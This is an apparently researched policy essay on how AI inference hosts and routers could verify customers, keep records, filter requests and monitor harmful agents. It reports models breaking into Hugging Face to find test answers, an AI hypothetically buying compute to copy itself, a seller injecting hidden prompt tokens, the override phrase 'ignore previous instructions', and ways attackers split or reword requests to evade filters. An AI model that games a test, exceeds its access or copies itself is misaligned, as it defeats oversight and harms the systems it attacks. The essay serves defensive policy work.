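Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. This would affect very few customers. Orders of this size usually involve negotiations with a sales team, and suppliers may already check these customers to make sure they will pay. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below or well above the threshold, leaving few borderline cases. The supplier would not need to see the customer's code or data.

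Most of these advantages disappear when a host sells replies by the token. The training run behind Egan and Heim's threshold cost ten million times OpenRouter's minimum purchase. Spending on hosted models probably ranges fairly evenly from hobbyists to large companies, so any threshold would have many customers just below it. Computation is also a poor guide to harm, since a customer-service program may send millions of harmless requests while an attack on one company needs far fewer. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models raise concerns about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons without needing much computing power. They leave those risks to other safeguards, and their proposal does not cover running models.

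Checks on individual requests would also intrude more on privacy than checks on training runs, since a training run reveals little about any particular person. Ansari compares checks on requests to surveillance of communications. Ansari describes the account checks that large providers already make as "not full regulatory KYC" (know your customer).

In their proposal, Egan and Heim consider the possibility of an AI model trying to obtain computing power, for example to copy itself, and argue that suppliers should confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An agent with an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet might be able to buy credits from a router without human involvement. Requiring a card tied to a bank account would make this harder, unless the agent could use its owner's card.

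### A tiered scheme for hosts

Egan and Heim also suggested light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold. Hosts could adapt this approach by adding a separate rule for resellers.

For small accounts, a host would confirm an email address and a phone number and require a card tied to a bank account. It would ask its payment processor whether the card had paid for an account that the host later closed. These checks would catch people who came back with the same card or phone and slow down programs that open accounts in bulk. They would miss anyone who had a second card, a stolen card or a friend willing to help.

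Customers would lose only a little privacy, because the payment processor would keep the card details. Some people in poorer countries would lose access because they have no bank card, or only a prepaid one. Hosts would lose some customers who prefer cryptocurrency, and others who give up when asked for a phone number.

The host would require customers who spend above a threshold, such as $500 a month, to verify their identity. A person would show a government ID, and a company would provide its registration and name its owners. Banned customers would then struggle to return on a large scale, and investigators could trace a big operation to a real person or company. But an attacker could keep their spending below the threshold, or use a shell company or somebody else's documents.

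An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts. Bank customers split their transactions in a similar way when US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting would be easier with hosts, because one agent can use accounts at several of them. Egan and Heim propose that suppliers share information to detect it, though US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It would find only customers who gave matching details to both companies.

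A host could catch cheaper attacks by requiring verified identity for certain capabilities regardless of spending, such as models that testers consider especially good at hacking, or sandboxes in which an agent's commands run. Ansari reports a partial precedent: Google's cloud business has special terms for designated models such as Claude Mythos, though these concern the logging of prompts and replies. For an open-weight model, the identity requirement would have much less effect if other hosts served the same model without it.

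Verifying customers' identities would reduce their privacy far more than the light checks do. The host or its contractor would hold copies of passports, which are attractive to thieves, and could link a customer's real name to everything they asked a model.

Checking customers' identities could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In a post on an AWS forum, *Unable to Complete AWS Customer Verification*, a customer in India described having only an Aadhaar card, a government-issued identity document, when AWS's form asked for a tax card, voter card, driving license or passport. One post can't show how common this is, but hosts would face similar problems in any country whose documents they didn't know well.

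The checks would also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Hosts would spend much less, but a small host would spread the cost over fewer customers, and some of those customers would move to a competitor that didn't ask for documents.

The rule for resellers would require them to attach a stable identifier to every request. This code would stay the same for each user but leave out the user's name, which the reseller would keep. The host in the earlier example could then block one user of the coding assistant without cutting off the rest, and report the code to OpenRouter so the small company could close that user's account. If OpenRouter gave every host the same code for that user, the hosts could also piece together an agent's run split among them.

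A user could still get a new code by opening another account with the small company, so the identifier would be only as reliable as that company's sign-up checks. A dishonest reseller could also make up codes or hide that it was reselling.

Users wouldn't have to show documents to the host, and people in poorer countries could still use local applications that accept local forms of payment. But a permanent code would let a host build a profile of someone's requests, and a code shared among hosts would reveal even more. Using a different code for each host would protect privacy better but make split runs harder to detect. Applications that currently work without accounts would have to add them. Routers might object because the codes would show hosts how many users each router has and which are most active.

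Competition would give hosts and resellers a reason to apply these checks loosely. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely neglected their reporting duties for more than a decade while regulators did not enforce them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, banks reported far more transactions, and their customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

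## What a host records, and how outsiders can check its claims

Knowing a customer's identity helps an investigator only if someone recorded what the customer's agent did. Hosts handle much of this evidence when they process requests, but many promise to delete it immediately, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they do.

### What reaches the host

A host can learn a lot from a single request by an agent. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes a decoy server that posed as a host. Scanners soon found it, and directories of "free" AI services listed it under the names of popular models. A real coding agent then connected and sent a request containing the conversation so far, file listings, the path of its working folder, and a full list of the tools it could use on the developer's machine. An honest host serving the same agent would receive the same material.

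| Item | How the host comes to have it | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and earlier conversation | The framework sends them with each step | The host promises not to keep them |
| Tool definitions | The framework lists the tools the model may use | The host promises not to keep them |
| Tool results | The framework copies them into the next request | The host promises not to keep them |
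| Replies, including tool calls | The host computes them | The host promises not to keep them |
| Time, model and number of tokens | The host needs them for billing | The host usually keeps them |
| Account | The request carries the customer's key or the router's | The host usually keeps it |
| Actions on the customer's machine | They never reach the host | There is nothing to keep |

A customer who altered the framework could shorten or falsify its reports of what the agent did, but the model would then be working from false information. Even an unaltered framework sends the host nothing about files the agent never opened, other programs on the same machine, or what happened to a system after the agent broke into it.

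### What survives zero data retention

Fireworks applies zero data retention to open models by default, whereas AWS stores text for certain Bedrock models. Together AI customers can turn on zero data retention by answering "No" in their settings to storing prompts or using their data for training. This applies only to requests made after the change, and Together AI warns that it cannot retrieve the text of those requests later.

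Under its August 2026 terms, OpenRouter sorts inputs into categories, but it doesn't store the inputs afterward or link the categories to an account unless the customer has turned on prompt logging. Customers who turn it on give OpenRouter a permanent license to use their text for its own business, including selling it in anonymized form. A separate feature saves text for the customer's own use. OpenRouter also temporarily stores some large jobs that it can't process in memory.

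OpenRouter sends requests to hosts that may keep text even when OpenRouter doesn't. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter's default setting allows hosts that may store data. A customer can exclude those hosts, or restrict a request to endpoints with zero data retention. Opting out of training excludes only the hosts that train on customers' data.

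Outsiders will find it harder to learn how long hosts keep the remaining records. Together AI generally keeps usage data for less time than other personal data, but may keep it longer to improve security. Its privacy policy doesn't give a number of days. OpenRouter sets different periods for different features and can change them by updating its documentation. An investigator who arrives a month after an attack therefore can't tell from these terms whether the host will still have even the times of the requests.

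Customers can choose zero data retention without giving a reason, so someone planning an attack can choose it too. A host could limit this by offering zero data retention only to customers whose identity it has verified. Honest customers would then have to give up some anonymity to keep their text private.

### The Dragos study

From July to November 2026, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos tested how AI services handle customers' data by sending them about two million prompts. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as a web link or the keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone opened the link or tried the keys, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and which service had received it.

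The researchers found that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run AI models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest break-in began in mid-July and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

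In the largest case, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They also obtained requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. This suggests they were copying traffic where it first arrived, so deleting text after processing would not have stopped them.

The thieves tested some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create new users and keys for Amazon Bedrock. If the accounts had belonged to real customers, the thieves could have used AI models under those customers' names, and AWS's identity checks would have identified the victims as the users.

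Other leaks did not require a break-in. On one marketplace, individual sellers offered access to models at the lowest prices and recorded and read the requests. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Anoni.net notes that Dragos did not name the marketplace or the three companies that attackers had broken into.

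The study also found requests going to companies the customer hadn't chosen. One router was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. The Hacker News reports that the researchers traced about 2,000 network paths and found several hundred systems they couldn't identify. They also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A company that can add text to a prompt can change what an agent does, and neither the customer nor the router would necessarily notice.

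A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. It also opened links from prompts the researchers sent to US companies reselling its models. A customer who chose a US company to keep text away from the lab would have been wrong about who received it.

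In one case, someone posted the secret link from a prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

Dragos's method is much better at proving that a company broke its promise than that it kept it. A host could store every prompt for years and still pass if nobody used the bait. An opened link is also weaker evidence than a stolen key, because an automated security scanner may open links without anyone reading the prompt. The three break-ins are a minimum count and don't show what share of hosts have this problem.

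### What the companies disclosed

Together AI disclosed on November 21 that an outsider had downloaded samples of customers' prompts. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the samples for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. One of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

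Together AI says a leaked credential exposed prompt samples it had stored. The samples came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on four days in June and July, and included five credentials planted by Dragos. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider also tested secrets found in the samples. Together AI says it had authorization to collect the prompts. Hosts that offer zero data retention to some customers may still store other customers' text for reasons unrelated to detecting misuse.

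Phala, another host, published a preliminary incident report and then a detailed one after an attacker breached one of its servers. Its main selling point is privacy, and it uses protected hardware meant to keep even its own staff from reading prompts. But Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed this protection. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware.

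Novita published a privacy notice about requests for MiniMax's models on its service. MiniMax, the Chinese company that develops those models, issued its own notice on November 24. According to anoni.net, MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests had the zero-retention setting.

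MiniMax has turned off the mechanism on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It says it found no sign that anything else had reached third parties in the requests it checked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of those models to treat any password or key in their prompts as exposed.

*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fireworks had disclosed a separate incident, its second, earlier in November. It exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking service. Although Fireworks did not store prompts to open models by default, it still held data that could be stolen.

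### OpenRouter as a supervisor of hosts

OpenRouter announced its response on November 22, three days after Dragos published the study. It dropped three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. Some belonged to companies that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. It also notified customers who might be affected, including customers of hosts that have published nothing. It will require assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's status. OpenRouter said the study showed no breach of its own systems.

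As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the hosts it removed. Miller reports that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. If so, they are probably not the three companies where Dragos found attackers, since Together AI's leak contained Dragos's bait and Together AI is not among the hosts Miller names.

A small host that gets most of its traffic from one router has a strong reason to meet that router's conditions, because it could lose most of its business quickly. OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, in the month up to November 11, and none after that date, so it may have acted against Phala before it announced anything. A router would have less power over Together AI and Fireworks, which also sell directly to customers.

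But outside researchers had to find the problems. The earliest break-in had gone on for about four months when Dragos published, and OpenRouter had presumably been relying on what hosts told it about their data practices. Its terms disclaim liability for errors in the model terms that describe those practices. OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, alongside its checks for forwarding. If it does both, it will supervise hosts better than it did in the summer of 2026, though hosts may learn to recognize the bait.

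In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, Rašić (2026) concludes that the zero-retention setting is "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", and that customers must choose and vouch for specific hosts themselves. Rašić blames hosts that broke their promises rather than any security breach. That explanation fits the companies that recorded or forwarded requests, but not the three that attackers broke into, where choosing the host carefully would not have made a customer safer.

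None of this shows how well OpenRouter or the hosts police their customers. The Dragos study tested whether companies protected harmless prompts, and a host could protect them perfectly while letting an agent attack strangers. To test policing, researchers would have to stage an attack on their own computers and measure how long the host took to react. OpenRouter requires written approval for red teaming, which might include such a test, and asking for approval would warn OpenRouter in advance.

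### Privacy and slow investigations

Keeping records for only a short time limits what an intruder can steal. The intruder at Together AI downloaded weeks-old prompts because the company had kept them. An intruder who copies traffic as it arrives gets only what customers send during the break-in. Short retention matters more when customers use agents, because agents' requests can include source code, passwords and private documents that the user never meant to send.

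Short retention also prevents a host from connecting actions spread over several days. Suppose an agent maps a company's servers on Monday, tries a list of passwords on Wednesday and copies files on Friday, starting a new conversation each day. Monday's requests could come from a security consultant, and Friday's from an employee making a backup. Someone who could read all three conversations would probably recognize an attack, but a host that deletes each one has to judge them separately. The problem is smaller if the agent does everything in one conversation, because the framework resends the earlier steps with each request.

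If a company reports that an AI agent attacked it a month earlier, the host may be able to list the accounts that were active at the time, but not determine what they were doing. Together AI reserves the right to disclose personal data to investigate wrongdoing, but it would have no prompts or replies to disclose for a customer with zero data retention. An innocent customer would also be unable to use the host's records to clear their name.

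Developers that keep records can investigate over much longer periods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. A host that deleted every conversation would struggle to produce such case studies.

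As a compromise, a host could classify each request as it passes and keep only the suspicious ones. OpenRouter sorts inputs into categories, which shows that classification at this scale is practical. To use those categories for oversight, though, OpenRouter would have to link them to accounts and change its promise to customers.

This compromise would work best against a request that is suspicious by itself, such as one asking the model to write ransomware. It would miss Monday's and Friday's requests in the earlier example if neither looked suspicious alone. The host also couldn't search old traffic for a newly discovered kind of attack. And a host that handled ten million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would store 10,000 innocent requests daily.

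To catch slower attacks, a host could have a classifier give every request a short label, such as "network scanning", then keep the label and delete the text. Three "network scanning" labels on one account within a week might justify closer monitoring. If someone stole the labels, they would reveal much less than the prompts would, but they would still show roughly what each customer was working on. They would also be weak evidence in a dispute, because nobody could check the classifier's labels against the deleted text.

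MiniMax's experience shows how customers might react to this compromise. Its system did roughly what the compromise requires. It scanned requests for security purposes and kept only fragments. But it did this to requests with a zero-retention setting, and it opened private links. A host that wants to keep flagged records would need to tell customers in advance what it looks for, what it keeps and for how long.

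### Confidential computing

Confidential computing offers a way to check some of these promises without trusting the host. It uses processors that can seal off part of a machine, so that the company operating the machine can't read what is inside. Miller describes how this works for AI models:

1. The host publishes the source code of the program that will handle prompts. Anyone can build the program and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if the program changes.
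2. The hardware produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, of which program is running inside the sealed part.
3. The customer's software compares the certificate with the published fingerprint. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed program can read it.
4. The sealed program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply. Public logs keep the certificates so that auditors can check later what was running on a given day.

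If the published program neither stores prompts nor sends them elsewhere, the certificate is much better evidence of zero data retention than a promise in a contract. But the host would also be unable to read conversations, even after a complaint. Its staff could still see which account was active and how much it used. A router between the user and the host couldn't read the text either, so it could no longer screen it for malware.

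The host could instead put a filter inside the sealed program, between the step that decrypts the prompt and the model. The certificate would prove that the filter was in place, even though no employee could read the prompts. The program could refuse dangerous requests and send out only an account number and a category, such as "suspected intrusion". Customers could read the code to see exactly what leaves the machine. A regulator or a router could check the certificates instead of relying on the host's word.

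Publishing the filter would let attackers practice against their own copy. The host could publish only the filter's fingerprint and have an auditor test the filter privately, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor. The certificates cover only the machines that produce them, so a host could run the filter on some servers and send some customers to servers without it, unless someone checked every endpoint.

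Recent failures show that these systems need close checking. NEAR AI, another host that uses protected hardware, did not password-protect an administrative route in the software inside the sealed part. A second flaw let outside requests reach that route, and an attacker ran malicious code inside the sealed part between November 6 and 8. The company teemoon had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software since July and flagged the missing password in August, but it missed the two further steps the attacker used.

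A researcher found that at Venice, which resells access to such hosts, the key for encrypting replies was sent outside the encryption. Someone who controlled Venice's servers could therefore substitute their own key and read the replies. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, from 2025.

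Few customers use confidential computing so far. Miller estimates that hosts relying on it carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day. Use could grow, since OpenAI said in November that it was testing a similar system. If the method spreads before hosts have put filters inside the sealed programs, they will be less able to oversee agents than they are now. Even with a filter inside, the certificate would prove only that the filter ran, and someone would still have to test whether it recognizes harmful agents.

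## How hosts filter requests and could recognize a harmful agent

A host can look for misuse in two ways as it processes requests. It can use a filter, which checks a single prompt or reply and can block it immediately. It can also monitor a customer's requests for signs of misuse across them, then question the customer or close the account. Customers usually control the filters, so someone planning an attack can leave them off. The host controls the monitoring, but the large cloud companies mostly describe monitoring for closed models.

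### Filters for open-weight models

Fireworks applies no filters to language models by default, according to Fireworks AI's *Model security*. Customers can add their own, such as Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Without a filter, any refusals come from the model's training. Customers can't turn those refusals off with a setting, according to Fireworks AI's *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?*, but they can choose a model that refuses less.

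Together AI offers optional filters. Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced that customers could screen any of the company's more than 100 open models by adding one parameter to a request. In July 2025 the company added a second filter that works the same way. Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025) puts the filter's response time at 8 milliseconds, which would barely slow an agent down. Neither announcement mentions a filter that runs by default.

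OpenRouter lets customers set up "guardrails" that can limit spending, restrict the choice of models and hosts, and screen text. According to OpenRouter, a guardrail has no effect until the customer assigns it to a person or an account key, or makes it the default for a workspace.

One of these guardrails looks for prompt injection, text meant to override a model's instructions. It compares messages with known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and can catch misspellings, look-alike letters and some hidden encodings. It also checks tool results, where an agent might pick up hostile text from a website. But it skips images, files and some other parts of a request, and OpenRouter calls it "a filter, not a security boundary". It is designed to protect the customer's agent from other people, not to catch a customer who uses an agent to attack someone.

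Amazon Bedrock customers can filter six categories of harmful content and choose how strict each filter is, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Since April 2026, a company's security team has been able to enforce the same settings across all the company's AWS accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) reports that these safeguards block "up to 88%" of harmful content. The filters can help a company supervise its own employees' agents, but an attacker has no reason to set them up.

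Microsoft is the main exception, because its filters are on by default. For the older version of its model catalog, *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes filters that block text a classifier rates as medium severity or higher for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Microsoft says the default settings also check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its training.

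Customers can turn these filters off for an individual endpoint, and the filters don't run if a customer connects through some other interfaces. If the filtering system fails or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. None of the default categories covers hacking, so if an agent asked how to gain administrator rights on a stranger's server, the request would probably pass every filter unless its wording resembled a jailbreak.

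Google's configurable filters are for its own Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Google once ran Llama Guard on the Llama models it hosted, but its 2025 documentation for Llama 4 says the hosted version no longer used it. Google Cloud explained that customers who wanted Llama Guard had to set it up separately and send it their prompts and the model's replies.

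### Monitoring that hosts run for themselves

AWS says it stores text from some closed models to detect abuse, but it doesn't say this about open-weight models. According to the documentation for its European cloud, it keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, and doesn't list any from other developers. AWS may still run automated checks on open-weight models without keeping the text. If it finds a possible violation, it may email the customer for an explanation, and it can suspend customers who don't answer.

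Google makes a similar distinction. It may log prompts to its own models to detect abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. But prompt logging for open models is off by default, according to Google Cloud's list of security controls. A customer on either cloud could therefore avoid the most detailed monitoring by choosing an open-weight model.

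Microsoft describes more thorough monitoring than the other companies do. Its system looks for repeated content or behavior that suggests abuse, then may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's replies. An AI model reviews the sample, and authorized employees can examine it if necessary. Customers can apply to turn off human review and the data storage associated with it, but Microsoft may continue the automated review and limit the access of customers it suspects of severe or repeated abuse.

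This monitoring is separate from the content filters, so turning off a filter shouldn't turn off the monitoring. It covers models that Microsoft labels "Azure Direct Models", so customers and outside researchers would have to check whether a given open-weight model has that label.

Some endpoints on OpenRouter have "Safety Retention", meaning they may keep prompts and replies to prevent abuse. Customers who require zero data retention can choose whether to allow these endpoints, so an attacker can use OpenRouter's privacy settings to avoid the hosts most likely to investigate.

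| Company | Filters for open-weight models | Can customers avoid them? | The company's own monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | None by default | Yes, by not adding any | Not described in its documentation on filters |
| Together AI | Optional | Yes, by not adding any | May monitor use |
| OpenRouter | Optional | Yes, by not assigning any | May screen inputs; customers can exclude hosts that keep text to prevent abuse |
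| Amazon Bedrock | Optional | Yes, by not setting any up | May run automated checks; stores text only for listed closed models |
| Microsoft | On by default | Yes, for each endpoint | Looks for patterns and reviews samples, for models it designates |
| Google Cloud | Llama Guard available separately for Llama 4 in 2025 | Yes, by not adding it | Prompt logging off by default for open models |

A host might have other, undisclosed safeguards, since publishing the details would help attackers evade them. It might also describe a filter that works badly, so testing the service would provide better evidence than reading the host's description of it.

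### Measuring what a host adds

To find out how much a host's filters add, a tester can compare its endpoint with an unmodified copy of the same model:

1. Get written permission from the host and any router involved, since contracts such as OpenRouter's forbid unapproved adversarial testing.
2. Download the published weights and run them on separate hardware. Use the same instructions, the same limit on the length of replies and the same amount of randomness as at the endpoint.
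3. Send the same prompts to both. Include harmful requests, legitimate requests on the same subjects, and ordinary requests such as summarizing a news article.
4. Count the refusals from each, and record separately any requests that a filter blocked.
5. Compare the results for each type of prompt.

If the requests go through a router, the tester should name one host and turn off automatic switching.

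Error messages can help distinguish a filter's block from a model's own refusal. Microsoft returns an error when it blocks a prompt, and labels a reply that its filter has cut off. OpenRouter returns a different error when a guardrail blocks a request. A model that refuses because of its training normally returns an ordinary reply that declines to help.

The number of prompts depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. A standard approximation is:

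n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, n is the number of prompts in each group, p is the refusal rate, and d is the difference between the two groups' refusal rates. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power). If the model refuses about 60% of harmful prompts and the tester wants to detect a difference of ten percentage points, each group needs about 380 prompts. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,500 per group.

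The formula treats the two groups as independent. Since the endpoint and the copy receive the same prompts, the tester can instead compare their answers to each prompt, which often requires fewer prompts.

The security company PointGuard AI ran a similar test on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model in Microsoft's catalog. Its *PointGuard Labs Report* found that jailbreaks succeeded 37% of the time without Microsoft's filters and 5% with them. About 25 prompts in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large. But the model still failed often in other critical areas with the filters on, so the jailbreak result doesn't carry over to other kinds of misuse.

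A host may also have changed the model, which would confound the comparison. It might have added hidden instructions to every prompt, or compressed the weights to save money by storing each one with fewer bits. These changes could make the model refuse more or less often. A tester could then mistake a side effect of compression for a safety filter, or miss a filter because compression had canceled out its effect.

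Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that such differences were common. They compared text from commercial endpoints with text from Meta's published weights for four Llama models, and 11 of the 31 endpoints produced a statistically different range of replies. Their test can detect a difference but not identify its cause. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) compared how well different hosts' versions of its Kimi K2 model produced tool calls, and also found significant differences. A badly formed tool call can cause an agent's action to fail or never happen.

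The ordinary prompts in the third step help detect this problem. If the endpoint and the copy also differ on news summaries, the host has probably changed the model or its settings, and the tester can't attribute a difference in refusals to a filter. If the host lets customers turn its filter off, the tester can avoid most of the problem by comparing the same endpoint with the filter on and off, as PointGuard AI did. PointGuard AI also found that the version on Microsoft's service gave results similar to copies downloaded from DeepSeek.

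Counting refusals doesn't show whether a host monitors use. A host that blocked no requests but closed abusive accounts within an hour would get the same result in this test as one that did nothing.

### Why filters miss an attack spread over many requests

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a British and American government test that gives an idea of how long an agent's attack can be. The simulated company network had about 20 machines, and the attack had 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, just over halfway, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

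The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately included a way through. But Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. If a customer uses the model through a host without filters, only the host's monitoring could stop an attack.

The leading US models averaged higher, at 28.5, but UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the models' service-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a customer with bad intentions may get more help from Kimi K3 on an unfiltered endpoint than from a more capable model behind safeguards.

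A hundred million tokens is a lot for one task, but it is only about one part in 250,000 of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, so a large host couldn't identify an attack of this size from its volume alone. If the average request contained 100,000 tokens, mostly earlier conversation that the framework resent, the attack would involve about 1,000 requests.

Most of those requests could look normal, like the separate steps of the Monday-to-Friday attack described earlier. Trying a password is an attack if the password belongs to someone else, but a filter that looks only for dangerous phrases would miss this. A filter can connect the earlier steps only if it is designed to, even when a single request contains them.

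Making the filter stricter would soon make it unusable for agents. Suppose it wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent. An agent making 1,000 harmless requests would then have a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Someone typing questions into a chat window would hardly notice the same filter.

### What a session-level monitor would examine

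A session-level monitor would treat an agent's whole run as one case. It would keep a short record of what the agent had done and update it with each request. Several kinds of evidence would be useful:

- **The task and the tools.** An agent with a tool for scanning networks deserves more attention if its task is to write marketing emails.
- **The targets.** A coding agent usually stays within one project, whereas an intruder moves to new machines. The monitor could check whether the addresses in the agent's commands belong to the customer.
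- **The order of events.** Finding a password, using it on another machine and then copying files is more suspicious than any of these alone.
- **Failures.** Hundreds of unsuccessful logins suggest that the agent doesn't have permission.
- **Reactions to refusals.** A customer whose agent keeps rewording a request that the model has refused may be looking for a way around its safeguards.
- **The model's reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the host generates that text. Ansari includes monitoring of this reasoning among the methods for checking how someone uses an AI system.

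The user's instructions don't always show whether an agent is doing harm. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later reported that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking for answers to the test. Monitoring only the original task would have shown an evaluation exercise. The agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, so monitoring its targets and failures would have provided much more evidence.

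Connecting the requests of one run is easy at first, because each request repeats most of the previous one. Many hosts already detect repeated text to reuse earlier computation. But a long run won't fit into a single conversation, so the framework may replace old messages with a summary or divide the work among several agents with separate conversations. The monitor would then have to connect the requests through the account key, the time of day and details such as the name of a target machine.

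An attacker who split the run across several accounts would make this even harder. OpenRouter would be better placed to run a session-level monitor than the hosts it routes requests to, if it could read the text and link it to an account.

The monitor wouldn't need to reread text it had already checked. If each of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example contained 2,000 new tokens, it would read two million tokens instead of 100 million. A small model could do this fairly cheaply and pass only the suspicious runs to a larger one.

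Microsoft's abuse monitoring comes closest to this among the systems described here, because it looks for repeated behavior. Microsoft's catalog also lists a check called Task Adherence, which isn't among the default filters. It compares an agent's tool calls with the user's instructions, so it could catch an agent that does something its user never asked for, but it would do little against one that follows instructions to attack someone.

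### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a host handles a million sessions a day and 20 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check of every alert keeps 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. These figures are illustrative, and real rates may be very different.

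| Stage | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a day | 20 | 999,980 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 18 | About 1,000 |
| The second check keeps the alert | About 14 | About 10 |

After the first stage, only about one alert in 57 is real. If the host closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers a day to stop 18 harmful sessions. Reviewing each alert for 15 minutes would take about 32 employees working eight-hour days.

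The second check leaves about 24 alerts, more than half of them real, and one person could review them in six hours. But the system then misses about six of the 20 harmful sessions, up from two. A host that wanted to miss fewer could keep more alerts and hire more reviewers.

This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may be hard to achieve. A security consultant testing a client's network uses many of the same commands as a criminal, so two AI models reading the same conversation would probably both flag it. If the second check kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the host would have about 200 false alerts and 14 true ones.

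A better second check would use different information. The host could look at the customer's history, find out who owns the target machines, or ask the customer for proof of permission. AWS's emails to customers could serve as such a check. But an agent may finish its attack before anyone replies, so the host might need to slow or pause the session while it waits. A wrongly flagged customer would then lose some time but keep the account.

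The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. With two harmful sessions a day, the same system would still produce about ten false alerts but only one or two true ones. Hosts with many security companies as customers would probably have more false alerts, and might need different settings for those customers.

### The cost of strict filters

Strict filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion. The company's analysts wanted AI models to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried advanced models through commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the services' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code.

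The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The model helped them finish in hours what would usually take days. Running it there also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face said the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

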